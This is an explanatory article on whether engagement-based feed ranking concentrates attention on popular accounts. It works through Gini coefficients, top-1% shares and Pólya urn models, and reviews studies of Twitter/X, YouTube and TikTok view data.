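# How engagement-based feed ranking concentrates attention on popular social media accounts

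## How ranked feeds work and how concentration is measured

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open an app such as X, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. A chronological feed shows the newest post first. The large platforms now rely mostly on engagement-based ranking, in which software estimates how likely the viewer is to react to each available post and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. These reactions, called engagement, include anything the platform can record, from a like, reply, share or click to the seconds a viewer spends on a post. Platforms have a commercial reason to rank this way. Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments comparing ranked with chronological feeds, users with ranked feeds consistently came back more often and stayed longer.

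A small share of accounts receives most of the views on social media platforms. Critics often blame the ranking, reasonably, because a system that promotes whatever drew reactions before should favour accounts that are already popular. But popular accounts may also post things that more people like, and an account with a million followers would reach more people than one with a hundred under almost any ordering. Separating these causes requires understanding how feeds are ranked and how concentration is measured.

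### From millions of posts to one list

The main platforms build their feeds in much the same way, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Scoring every post for every viewer would take far too long, so the software first runs a quick, rough search that cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. Candidates from accounts the viewer follows are called in-network, and the rest are called out-of-network. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed, "For You", on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In X's accompanying description, a component named Thunder supplies the in-network posts, and another named Phoenix Retrieval searches the rest of the platform.

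X removes some candidate posts before scoring any. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, a walk-through for engineers, lists these as duplicates, posts that are too old, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words.

A statistical model then predicts how likely the viewer is to engage with a post in each of several ways, such as liking, replying or sharing. It bases these predictions on how people with similar habits reacted to similar posts. Past behaviour affects the predictions far more than age or location, mainly because there is so much data on it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

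To turn several predictions into one score, the system multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with an 8% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and goes above it, although fewer viewers are likely to react to it at all. The weights therefore express a choice about which reactions matter, and platforms have chosen differently: in 2023 YouTube ranked mainly by expected watch time, while Facebook combined likes, other reactions, comments and reshares. (Twitter and X have published parts of their own scoring rules.)

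Finally, the system adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. On X, one adjustment lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the feed. Another changes the scores of out-of-network posts.

The order of posts matters because hardly anyone reads to the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. A post far enough down the list gets no impressions. An impression, or view, is one showing of a post to one viewer.

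### Where past popularity enters

An account's popularity can matter at several points in this outline, even though nothing in it singles out famous accounts. Ranking is more responsible for some of these effects than for others.

The plainest reason popular accounts get more attention is that they have more followers. A post by an account with a million followers is an in-network candidate in up to a million feeds, compared with up to a hundred for an account with a hundred followers. The same is true in a chronological feed, which Narayanan notes also has rich-get-richer effects. Out-of-network posts weaken the link between follower count and reach. In a purely algorithmic feed, where following an account had no effect on what a user saw, each post would find its audience by topic and predicted appeal, and follower counts would not matter. Narayanan treats this as an idealised case that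 no platform follows completely.

Popular accounts can also benefit from early reactions. A post that goes out to a large following gets its first likes sooner, and those likes can then inform the predictions for everyone else. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes this for the code that Twitter released in 2023. The inputs to the prediction include the author, the author's network and any initial engagement, along with the text and thousands of other signals. That system is no longer in use, but X's code from May 2026 attaches engagement counts and a score for mutual follows to candidate posts, so the information is still available. This does not prove that these numbers change a post's score much, and their influence is hard to trace inside a large neural network.

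Established authors also have longer engagement records, and the model tends to rank an author's next post highly for viewers who have engaged with their earlier posts. For a new post, the model relies on the content at first, then on behaviour as reactions accumulate. The author-diversity adjustment only partly offsets the advantage of established authors, because it limits how often an author appears in one person's feed but not how many people's feeds the author appears in.

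The position effect is the extra attention a post gets because of where it appears in the feed, whatever its content. If a viewer engages with the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, the system has to estimate how much of that reflects taste and how much reflects the habit of looking at the top. Engineers try to correct for this effect. To the extent that they fail, a high position brings more reactions, which raise the next prediction and lead to another high position.

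### Gini coefficients and top shares

The top 1% share is the percentage of all views, or of all engagement, that goes to the most popular 1% of accounts. If 10,000 accounts get a million views in total and the 100 most viewed get 600,000 of them, the top 1% share is 60%. If every account got the same number of views, it would be 1%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, takes in the whole distribution. It compares every account with every other account, averages the differences, and divides by twice the mean. For n accounts with views x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and a mean of m views:

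G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²m)

The result is 0 if all accounts have the same number of views, and it approaches 1 as a single account takes everything.

If five accounts have 1, 1, 1, 2 and 95 views, the mean is 20. The three accounts with one view do not differ from one another. Their differences from the account with two views add up to 3 (3 × 1), and their differences from the account with 95 views add up to 282 (3 × 94). The accounts with 2 and 95 views differ by 93. The sum is 378, which doubles to 756 because the formula counts each pair in both directions. Dividing by 2 × 5² × 20 = 1,000 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.756. The maximum for n accounts is 1 − 1/n, which occurs when one account gets all the views. That maximum is 0.8 for five accounts and almost exactly 1 for a platform with millions.

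Neither the Gini coefficient nor the top 1% share is enough alone. If one of 100 accounts has half the views and the other 99 share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.49. It is also 0.49 if 49 accounts have no views and the other 51 share them all equally, but the top 1% share falls from 50% to about 2%. People who complain about a few giant accounts are describing a distribution like the first, while people who complain that half of all users have no audience are describing one like the second.

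The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on which accounts are counted. Adding five accounts with no views to the five-account example above raises it from 0.756 to 0.878, though nobody's audience has changed. Researchers who leave out inactive or unseen accounts will report a lower figure for the same platform than researchers who include them.

### Early luck and the Pólya urn

Cumulative advantage, or rich-get-richer, is a process in which having attention now raises the chance of getting more later. In its simplest form, preferential attachment, new attention goes to accounts in proportion to what they already have. Mathematicians have studied this since the 1920s using a thought experiment called Pólya's urn, named after George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

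In a Pólya urn model of follower growth, each ball represents a follower. Suppose two equally good accounts, A and B, start with one follower each, and every newcomer follows one of them with a probability equal to that account's current share of followers. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick A or B. If the first picks A, A has two of the three followers, so the second picks A with probability 2/3. The chance that A gains both newcomers is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gains both is also 1/3, as is the chance that each account gains one.

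The same pattern holds however long the process runs. After 98 newcomers, when there are 100 followers, A may have any number of them from 1 to 99. All 99 outcomes are equally likely, so a 99-to-1 split is as probable as a tie. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general result: A's share settles to a fixed value that is uniformly random between 0 and 1. In half of all runs, one of two accounts of equal merit therefore ends up with more than three quarters of the followers.

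Economists call this lock-in. The first newcomer raises the share of the account they follow from 50% to 67%. Once there are a thousand followers, one more changes an account's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the effect of early luck is permanent.

In this model, proportional feedback preserves a lead that arose by chance but does not, on average, increase the leader's share of followers. If A has three of the first four followers, its share is 75%. The next follower has a 3/4 chance of joining A, which would raise its share to four out of five, or 80%, and a 1/4 chance of going elsewhere, which would lower it to three out of five, or 60%. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is again 75%. The same calculation works for any share at any time. A's lead in number of followers will probably grow, since three against one may become 75 against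 25, but its expected share stays the same.

An account can gain an advantage through the luck of having joined early. Suppose each new member of a network links to existing members in proportion to the links they already have. Once the network has n members, the kth member to join can expect to have about √(n/k) times as many links as they started with. In a network of a million members, the hundredth to join can expect about 100 times their starting number, while the 250,000th can expect only about twice theirs.

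### When the leader pulls away

The gap between equally good accounts widens on average only if an account's rate of gaining followers rises more than proportionally with its popularity. The standard model makes each account's chance of gaining the next follower proportional to its current follower count raised to a power α. The urn above has α = 1. The table shows what happens to an account with three of the first four followers under different values of α.

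| Power α | Chance that the next follower picks the leader | Leader's expected share afterwards (now 75%) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 72.7% | Shares become equal |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | Shares settle at a random split |
| 2 | 90% | 78% | One account takes everything |

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) states that one competitor eventually wins every further draw if and only if the power α is above 1. The reason is easiest to see if each account gains followers independently, with an average wait of 1/k^α for the next follower when it already has k. With α = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. An account would therefore gain infinitely many followers in a finite time, and the first to do so would leave its rival stuck at whatever number it had reached. With α = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and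 so on. Their sum grows without limit, so neither account gains infinitely many followers in a finite time. Pemantle notes that chance near the start decides the winner when the two competitors are equal, and that an inferior competitor can still end up with the monopoly when they are not.

A feed can concentrate attention on popular accounts if the top positions take most of the attention. In *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, Germano and Sobbrio (2018) worked out when this happens in a ranking that follows popularity. In their model, people arrive one at a time and each clicks on one website. The chance of a click depends on how well the site's content suits the person and on the site's ranking weight raised to a power α, called attention bias. After each click, the search engine moves the weights slightly towards the latest pattern of choices.

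When two sites have the same content, each draws clicks in proportion to its ranking weight raised to the power α. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and α = 1, they draw 60% and 40% of the clicks, so the weights don't change. If α = 2, the clicks split in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, and the leading site draws 69%. This raises its weight, so it draws a still larger share in the next round. If α = 0.5, it draws only 55%, and its lead shrinks. Germano and Sobbrio proved in general that the ratio of expected clicks between two such sites shrinks when α is below 1, stays constant at 1 and grows above 1. Their model assumes that all users make the same search and infer nothing from the ranking. They did not estimate α for any real platform, so whether a given feed's α exceeds 1 has to be measured separately.

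Ranked feeds may concentrate attention because sorting can turn small differences in score into large differences in attention. If one post has a predicted engagement of 5.1% and another 5.0%, they are practically tied, but one has to go first. If the first position gets three times the attention of the second, a 2% edge in predicted engagement becomes a 200% edge in attention. Personalized ranking softens the effect, since a post that comes first for one viewer may come tenth for another. Narayanan gives a similar example in which a post that is 10% more engaging ends up with a hundred times the reach through compounding. Both examples are hypothetical.

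The rule about proportional feedback holds only for accounts of equal appeal. If A wins 10% more followers than B for every follower it already has, A's share will slowly approach 100% even at α = 1. By the time A has a million followers, B will have about 285,000, ignoring chance. So a ranking that gave accounts exposure merely in proportion to their popularity could still turn a modest difference in quality into a large difference in audience.

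### Four explanations for the same skew

Concentrated attention could come from differences in appeal, users copying one another, the follower network or ranking. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026) combine all four in one equation in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*. The attention a user gives a channel in the next round is a weighted sum of the channel's quality, its share of all engagement on the platform in the last round, and the last-round engagement of the people who influence that user. The share of engagement represents the platform's ranking. The influence term represents copying, and the network is represented by who influences whom.

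When Ravazzi and colleagues removed quality from their model but kept copying and ranking, a single channel always ended up with all the engagement, provided that influence could travel from any user to any other. Their ranking term is only proportional, as in the urn model, but an account in the urn model keeps every follower it has won, and that growing stock steadies the shares. In their model only the latest round of engagement counts, so random swings continue at full strength until all but one of the channels have disappeared. A monopoly can thus arise by drift, without any built-in tendency for the leader to gain. Without the ranking term, several channels could survive.

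In the model, each channel's chance of winning has two parts: its initial support, with influential users counting for more, and a correction added by the ranking. The same number of early fans can therefore help one channel more than another, depending on where those fans sit in the network, and the ranking can strengthen or reverse that advantage. When every channel has some quality, no monopoly is permanent. But if quality counts for little, one channel can dominate for a long time before another replaces it, and an observer during that period would probably attribute its success to talent.

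That mistake is hard to avoid with data on popularity alone, because two different models can produce the same data. In one, A and B are equally good and gain followers as in Pólya's urn. In the other, nobody copies anybody: A has a fixed appeal p, drawn once at random between 0 and 1, and each newcomer independently follows A with probability p and B otherwise. The chance that the first three newcomers choose A, A and B in that order is 1/12 in both models: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 in the urn, and the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p in the fixed-appeal model. The two models give every possible sequence the same probability, a consequence of a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that Pemantle uses to analyse the urn. Someone with a complete record of who followed whom, and when, could therefore not tell whether luck or merit had produced it.

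A match this exact is specific to the proportional urn, and Pemantle calls the property behind it "a stroke of luck". A less exact version of the problem arises in research on how behaviour spreads. In simple contagion, each exposure has its own independent chance of passing the behaviour on, while in complex contagion, exposures reinforce one another. *Emergent contagion complexity* (2026) demonstrates that a mixture of simple contagions with different strengths can look like a complex one when analysts fit a single rule to all of them. The two can sometimes be separated with detailed data over time, using a method the paper proposes. But a Gini coefficient or a top 1% share contains far less information than a time series, and a high value of either is compatible with all four explanations.

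If history could be rerun with the same accounts, the two cases would give different results. With fixed appeal, the same account should win nearly every time unless the two accounts are closely matched, whereas in the urn the winner changes from run to run. An experimenter can test the other explanations in a similar way, by hiding popularity counts so that users have less to copy, or by changing only the order of the posts while keeping the posts and followers the same.

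## Twitter's count of who was seen in August 2021

In 2021 anyone could look up a Twitter account's followers and likes, but only the company could count its views. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2021) counted views for August of that year from Twitter's logs of its ranked timeline. Seven of the eight researchers worked at Twitter, and their data covered more than 100 million authors. The main result was that the top 1% of authors received almost 80% of all views, according to Lazovich's (2022) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

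That 1% was about a million accounts. On average, each of them got nearly 400 times as many views as an account in the other 99%.

Twitter logged a view when at least half of a post was visible for at least half a second, whether or not the person read it. The researchers added up the views of everything each author posted in August 2021. They included only authors who had at least one follower and at least one post that Twitter had selected for someone's timeline. The data include authors who met these conditions but got no views. Since the conditions excluded people with hardly any audience, inequality among everyone who posted was probably even higher.

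Some of the gap comes from how much people post, since each post is another chance to collect views. The Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter produced 97% of all tweets by US adults between 12 June and 12 September 2021, counting replies and reshares. Monthly view totals do not show how much of an account's lead comes from posting more often and how much from getting more views per post.

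### Likes, replies and reshares

The researchers made the same count for likes, replies, profile clicks, Retweets (sharing a post with one's own followers) and quote Tweets (sharing it with a comment added). All were extremely unequal, with Gini coefficients above 0.95 and more than 70% going to the top 1% of authors. Profile clicks were the least concentrated and quote Tweets the most, with almost 90% of quote Tweets going to the top 1%. For each type of engagement, at least a fifth of authors received none in the whole month.

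According to Lazovich, concentration rises roughly with the effort a reaction takes. The rarity of a reaction probably matters too. If 100 million authors received only 10 million quote Tweets, at least 90 million authors would have none, however evenly the quote Tweets were spread. Profile clicks fit neither explanation, because they are rarer than views and take more effort but were less concentrated. Perhaps readers mostly click on the profiles of people they don't already know, which would favour less famous authors.

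### Why the researchers preferred top shares

The Gini coefficient is a poor tool for comparing distributions as lopsided as these, because it is already close to its maximum of 1 when nearly everyone has almost no views. If 95% of authors have no views and the other 5% share them equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.95 and the top 1% of authors have 20% of the views. If 99% have no views and the other 1% share them equally, the Gini coefficient rises only to 0.99, while the top 1% share rises to 100%.

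Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*. They tried to avoid it by taking logarithms of the counts, which shrinks the largest values, but the result was still close to 1 in many of their datasets.

The Twitter researchers compared seven measures of inequality, including the Atkinson index, which gives extra weight to people at the bottom. They wanted a measure that non-experts could understand, that stayed stable when they resampled the authors, and that clearly separated distributions with different amounts of skew. Top shares did best, partly because a manager can easily understand "the top 1% of authors get 80% of views", whereas a change of 0.01 in the Gini coefficient means little to most people. Top shares failed only the decomposition test. The top 1% shares of separate groups of authors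 cannot be combined into the figure for the whole platform, because someone in the top 1% of a small group may be near the bottom overall.

A top share also doesn't show how views were divided below the cut-off. If the top 1% had 80% of views and everyone else split the rest equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.79. The actual figure was above 0.95, so views were also very unequal within the other 99%. Most of them had far fewer views than the average for their group.

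### In-network and out-of-network views

To find out which parts of the system contributed most to the inequality, the researchers sorted views by the reason Twitter had shown the post. Twitter showed some out-of-network posts because an account the reader followed had liked them, and others because the network of follows suggested shared interests. A miscellaneous group included posts related to the reader's recent searches and posts by authors whom the reader's contacts had just followed. The researchers put posts on topics the reader followed in a separate category because these could be in-network or out-of-network.

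In-network views were the least concentrated and the miscellaneous out-of-network group was the most.

| Views or reactions, August 2021 | Share of the top 1% | Share of the other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| All views | almost 80% | just over 20% |
| In-network views | about 77% | about 23% |
| Views from some out-of-network sources | close to 99% | about 1% |
| Quote Tweets | almost 90% | just over 10% |

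The 99% figure reflects both how few authors a source picked and how unevenly it divided views among them. The researchers counted authors at zero if a source had never shown their posts, so a source that picked posts from only one author in a hundred would have a top 1% share of 100% even if it gave each of those authors the same number of views. They also calculated the top 1% separately for each source, so the authors in it may differ from one source to another.

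Counting out-of-network posts also raised the top 1% share of views only slightly, from about 77% for in-network views alone to almost 80% for all views. Most of the concentration was already there in what people saw from accounts they had chosen to follow, although Twitter ranked those posts too.

Lazovich and colleagues suggest that follower counts explain the difference between sources. An in-network post can reach only the author's followers, so its views should grow roughly in proportion to follower count. A post that spreads through followers' likes can also reach those followers' own followers, so each new follower can add many potential viewers. If so, out-of-network views should grow faster than follower counts, and this faster growth is the condition under which popular accounts increase their lead over equally good rivals.

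When the researchers grouped authors by number of followers, average views rose at a similar rate for in-network posts and for the miscellaneous out-of-network group. However, authors with similar followings did not share the two kinds of views equally evenly. Out-of-network views were much more concentrated than in-network views among authors with few followers, but the two were almost equally concentrated among those with the most followers.

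This made out-of-network reach something like a lottery for small accounts. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 accounts with 50 followers each average 100 in-network views and 20 out-of-network views a month. The in-network views might be spread fairly widely, while ten accounts get 2,000 out-of-network views each and the other 990 get none. Unlike accounts with very large followings, most small accounts could not count on being recommended to strangers.

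X has since replaced the system behind these figures, so the 2021 breakdown by source is weak evidence of which accounts benefit from out-of-network posts today.

### What removing ranking would have done

The August 2021 count shows where views were concentrated, but without a comparison to an unranked Twitter, it cannot show how many views the top 1% would have lost if Twitter had stopped ranking posts. Lazovich and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the algorithm's influence from the follower network's. Researchers have since directly compared what accounts post with what Twitter shows. For example, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.72 for the tweets published by accounts that volunteers followed and 0.83 for the tweets Twitter displayed from those accounts.

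In *Random Isn't Always Fair*, Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) explain why showing posts in random order can spread views less evenly. All five researchers worked at Twitter, and four had also worked on the August 2021 count. Their argument depends on the rough first search for candidate posts.

In a hypothetical example, ten readers each have four candidate posts by different authors and look only at the top one. One of the ten authors, J, is a candidate for all ten readers but usually ranks last. Each author ranks first for exactly one reader, so with ranking every author gets one view. If the order is random instead, J has a one-in-four chance of being seen by each reader and can expect 2.5 views. Six of the other authors are candidates for only three readers each, so they can expect 0.75. Ranking therefore reduces the views of an author whom the first search had made a candidate for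 every reader.

This can happen on a real platform. When the first search finds too few posts for a reader, engineers may fill the gap with popular ones, which then become candidates for many readers without suiting any of them especially well. Bower and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 2,000 readers and 1,000 items. They made ten items much more likely to become candidates and gave them low relevance scores. When items were shown in random order, the top 1% received more than 20% of views, far more than when they were ranked.

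The simulation assumes the imbalance that produces this result, so it does not show how common that imbalance was on Twitter, but the researchers say they had seen random ordering increase inequality in practice. The effect of removing ranking depends on which posts are left to choose from.

Pecile and colleagues take a stronger position, concluding that inequality is structural rather than an incidental by-product of algorithms. They found that concentration on X, YouTube and the smaller network Gab stayed fairly stable over time, including in a set of climate posts on X from June to November 2021. But stability is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a ranking system that ran throughout the period could also keep concentration stable, and they did not compare any platform with and without one. They also found that datasets from the same platform had similar levels of concentration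 even on different topics, and they suggest recommendation systems as one possible reason.

### Twitter in 2014

Attention on Twitter was already highly concentrated before the company began ranking the main timeline in 2016. In *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, Zhu and Lerman (2015) followed 5,600 randomly chosen users from March to October 2014. The top 1% had about 60% of the followers, 66% of the mentions and 50% of the retweets. The Gini coefficient was 0.94 for followers and 0.90 for retweets. Posting was much less concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59 for the number of tweets users had posted.

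The samples behind the 2014 figure of 50% for retweets and the 2021 figure of more than 70% are too different to show that ranking caused the rise. A few accounts with tens of millions of followers receive a large share of all attention on Twitter, and a random sample of 5,600 users will almost certainly miss them. The 2014 figures therefore probably understate concentration across the whole platform.

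Zhu and Lerman's record of how followings changed is more useful. The more often people retweeted a user, the more likely that user was to gain followers. Mentions by others brought new followers mainly to users who already had the most. In an average two-week period, the monitored users followed about 21 new accounts and dropped about 19. Accounts with more than 1,000 followers were far less likely to lose one than accounts with fewer than 100. Accounts that people retweeted often were also far less likely to lose followers. Followers became slightly more concentrated over the months of the study.

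This fits cumulative advantage, but it would also happen if some people wrote better posts. Zhu and Lerman only observed users, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

A feedback loop is not enough on its own to widen the lead of the most popular accounts. Zhu and Lerman fitted a model to their data in which the rate at which an account gains followers depends on its retweets raised to one power and its mentions raised to another. They estimated these powers at 0.63 and 0.87 for the most-followed fifth of users, so doubling an account's retweets would increase the followers it gains from them by only about 55%. By this estimate, growth within that group was less than proportional, although the group as a whole gained followers more easily than other users and kept them better. The model fitted individual accounts only loosely.

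### When the follower network carries old advantages

If attention turns into followers, a ranking system can leave a mark that remains after someone switches it off. This is central to Lum and Lazovich's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*. Both had worked on the August 2021 count. They start from a common definition of amplification, which compares the reach a group of accounts gets with the reach it would have had under some neutral alternative:

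amplification = views under the platform's algorithm / views under the neutral alternative

The usual neutral baseline is a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Lum and Lazovich object that the list of followed accounts isn't neutral. Twitter suggested accounts to follow, ranked search results, limited the spread of some posts through moderation, and applied hand-written rules about which items could appear next to each other. All of these, like the main feed, affected whom people came across and therefore whom they followed. A chronological feed built on those follows reflects all the earlier favouritism, so a measure that divides by exposure in that feed cancels the favouritism out.

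Lum and Lazovich demonstrated this with a simulation of 100 accounts that were identical except that the ranking gave some of them an undeserved bonus. In each round, every account posted a random number representing its current interests. The ranked feed showed readers the posts closest to their own number, but treated the favoured accounts as closer than they were. Readers then followed each account they saw with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, the researchers compared the ranked feed with a chronological one.

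When the bonus applied from the start, the ratio was about 1 however large the bonus was, because the favoured accounts had already collected so many extra followers that they did just as well in the chronological feed. A researcher would have concluded that the algorithm amplified nobody. When the first 50 rounds were fair and the bonus came afterwards, the same method showed that a large bonus gave the favoured accounts about four times as many views. If the bonus was substantial at first and then shrank, the ratio fell below 1, wrongly suggesting that the platform was treating its former favourites unfairly.

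Real users choose whom to follow more carefully than the simulated ones, so the fourfold figure is not an estimate for Twitter. But the same reasoning applies to the 77% of in-network views that went to the top 1%. Years of suggestions and ranked feeds had helped influence who had followers by August 2021, so the platform contributed to that share as well as to the out-of-network excess.

Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system. Narayanan similarly argues that a platform's effects emerge from its design and its users together, much as a new road can slow traffic across a whole network. Defining the algorithm as the entire system leaves nothing outside it for comparison. Lum and Lazovich accept this, and propose that platforms track inequality of views directly, along with a measure of whether readers like what they see. This approach needs no neutral alternative,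 but it cannot show how much of the inequality the system caused. Experiments can still show how concentration responds when a platform changes one component and leaves the rest alone.

### Gaps between demographic groups

Top shares appealed to Twitter's researchers partly because they require no personal data. Companies often don't know their users' race or age, and may have legal or ethical reasons not to find out. A measure of inequality among individuals would be more useful if it also indicated gaps between groups, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Suppose two women get 10 likes each and two men get 40 each. If one of the women swapped totals with one of the men, both groups would average 25, but the Gini coefficient wouldn't change because the four numbers would be the same.

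Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, tested whether days with more inequality among individual Twitter users in 2021 also had larger gaps between demographic groups. They used 269 million tweets by about 174,600 US users who had tweeted in every month of the year and whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. For each day, they added up the likes and retweets each author received, calculated the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share, and measured the differences between group averages. They compared the daily inequality and group-gap measures using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

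The correlations between individual and group inequality reached 0.61 for groups defined by a single trait, such as gender, race or age, and 0.78 for groups defined by two traits. They were weaker when the researchers compared only the best-off group with the worst-off. There was no clear relationship for political affiliation alone. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) also reports a positive correlation, in simulated networks.

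The correlation of 0.78 may overstate the link. Ghosh and colleagues measured the average gap in numbers of likes and retweets, which grows whenever total engagement grows. If women average 10 and men 12 on one day, and 20 and 24 on the next, the measured gap doubles although men are 20% ahead on both days. A few viral posts can raise total engagement and the top 1% share on the same day, which would produce a correlation even if no group had gained on another. The comparison of best-off and worst-off groups avoids this problem because it uses a ratio, and it showed a weaker correlation. Ghosh and colleagues call for experiments to test whether reducing inequality among individuals would narrow the gaps between groups.

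## Views, interactions and earnings compared across platforms

Twitter's researchers could count every view because they worked from the company's own logs. Researchers outside a platform usually find posts through keyword searches, recommendations or lists of well-known accounts, which rarely turn up posts that nobody watched. To measure how attention is spread across all uploads, they need a sample in which an unwatched video is as likely to appear as a popular one.

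### Videos that almost nobody watches

Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address, so a researcher can sample the site by guessing identifiers. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dialing for Videos*, with data from 2022. About 18 quintillion identifiers are possible, and nearly all of them belong to no video. The team made guessing practical partly by using YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization, so that one query tests many identifiers. Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers, writes in *How big is YouTube?* that such shortcuts made the search about 32,000 times as efficient. RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* reports that the team still made 1.87 billion wrong guesses for each video it found, and collected 10,016 videos. Dividing 18 quintillion by 1.87 billion gives an estimate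 of roughly ten billion videos on the site.

Most of these videos had very few views. IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats* reports a median of 35 views and a mean of 5,868, while RedShark News reports 41 views for the typical video. The mean is more than a hundred times the median because a few very popular videos raise it. Videos with at least 10,000 views made up about 4% of the sample but received most of the views.

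The team now uses a faster method that takes a few hours, and it publishes new samples on a public dashboard (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026, *TubeStats and TokStats*). A YouTube video with 150 views has more views than about two thirds of all videos on the platform, and one with more than 1,000 is in the top 10%.

A sample of ten thousand videos out of ten billion is too small to give a reliable top 1% share of views. It includes only one video in a million, so the chance that it contains even one of YouTube's thousand most-watched videos is about 0.1%. Because the biggest hits are missing, the sample's mean of 5,868 views is probably too low, and so is any top share calculated from it.

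Figures for channels come from less random samples. Munger and colleagues (2025) cite a 2018 study by Bärtl in which 3% of YouTube channels received 85% of the views. In their own sample of political channels, the top 3% received 72.8%. Their sample was hand-picked and probably leaves out most of the channels without an audience, so the lower figure does not show that views are spread more evenly among political channels.

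Even huge datasets miss many accounts with small audiences. *TubeCensus* (2026) lists 106 million YouTube channels, using pages saved by the Internet Archive. A sample of 34,000 of those channels averaged 46.3 videos each, which implies that the listed channels have 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos, only 30–36% of the estimated number on YouTube. The Archive saves the pages of small channels less often, so the missing videos probably come disproportionately from channels that few people watch.

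Including every unseen video also has a drawback. Zheng and colleagues note that many uploaders do not seem to want a broad audience. Six views are enough for a birthday video meant for six relatives, and counting it as a loser in the competition for attention makes that competition look harsher than it is. Random samples are therefore more informative about what people upload than about how attention is divided among people who are trying to get it.

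According to Zheng and colleagues, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025) compared view counts on X with those in the random YouTube sample and found that views were distributed much more unequally on X.

### TikTok's minimum audience

TikTok is a useful comparison because its main feed, the "For You Page", relies far less on whom the viewer follows. If the follower network were the main cause of concentration, attention on TikTok should be more evenly spread.

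Researchers can sample TikTok because the first half of each video's identifier records the second it was posted. The second half could take 4.3 billion values, but many of its digits hardly vary. In *Political supply on TikTok*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025) cut the possibilities to 400,000 for each second and tried them all. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) used a similar search to collect more than 99% of the posts from one full hour, along with one minute from each hour of a day. View counts in the full hour clustered around 100.

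The typical YouTube video gets a few dozen views over its whole life, whereas TikTok seems to show most new videos to a small trial audience before deciding whether to show them more widely. But a minimum audience does little to limit concentration. If 9,900 videos get 100 views each and another 100 get a million each, the top 1% have 99% of the views.

Guinaudeau and colleagues collected 3.6 billion US TikTok posts from October 2024 to October 2025, with coverage that settled at around 85%. About 1% of the posts were political, and these drew 3% of the viewing. The researchers conclude that TikTok lets more people reach an audience, but that attention is extremely concentrated on a small elite of producers.

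They also conclude that follower counts on TikTok reflect attention but do not drive it. On this view, people become popular because the feed shows their videos, and they gain followers afterwards. This is plausible for a feed built around recommendations, but a correlation between followers and views would look much the same if each helped to produce the other, so the descriptive data cannot establish which causes which.

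An earlier comparison suggested that followers matter less on TikTok than on YouTube. Penn State's *TikTok lowers barriers to virality, keeps tight control through algorithm* describes research published in 2022 by Kevin Munger, Benjamin Guinaudeau and Fabio Votta. They began with 865 accounts that used hashtags about the 2020 US election, then searched among the accounts that interacted with them. They labelled nearly 2,000 accounts by hand, then trained software to find more, and ended with 11,546 political accounts and nearly two million videos.

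In one study, the ratio of views between an account's most popular video and its median video was 64 on TikTok and 40 on YouTube, so a TikTok account's audience varied more from one video to the next. Views also followed subscriber numbers more closely on YouTube. But the YouTube sample was only the 33 most popular political channels. Large channels with loyal subscribers have a high median, which lowers the ratio, so some of the gap may come from comparing very large channels with ordinary accounts. Matching accounts by size would make the comparison fairer.

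The ratio is also weak evidence about whether one viral video brings lasting growth. If a hit permanently enlarged an account's audience, later videos would get closer to the peak's views and raise the median. The typical video gets one sixty-fourth of the peak's views, which suggests that most of the extra audience leaves. The evidence is weak because an account whose hit came last week would have the same ratio whether or not its new audience stayed.

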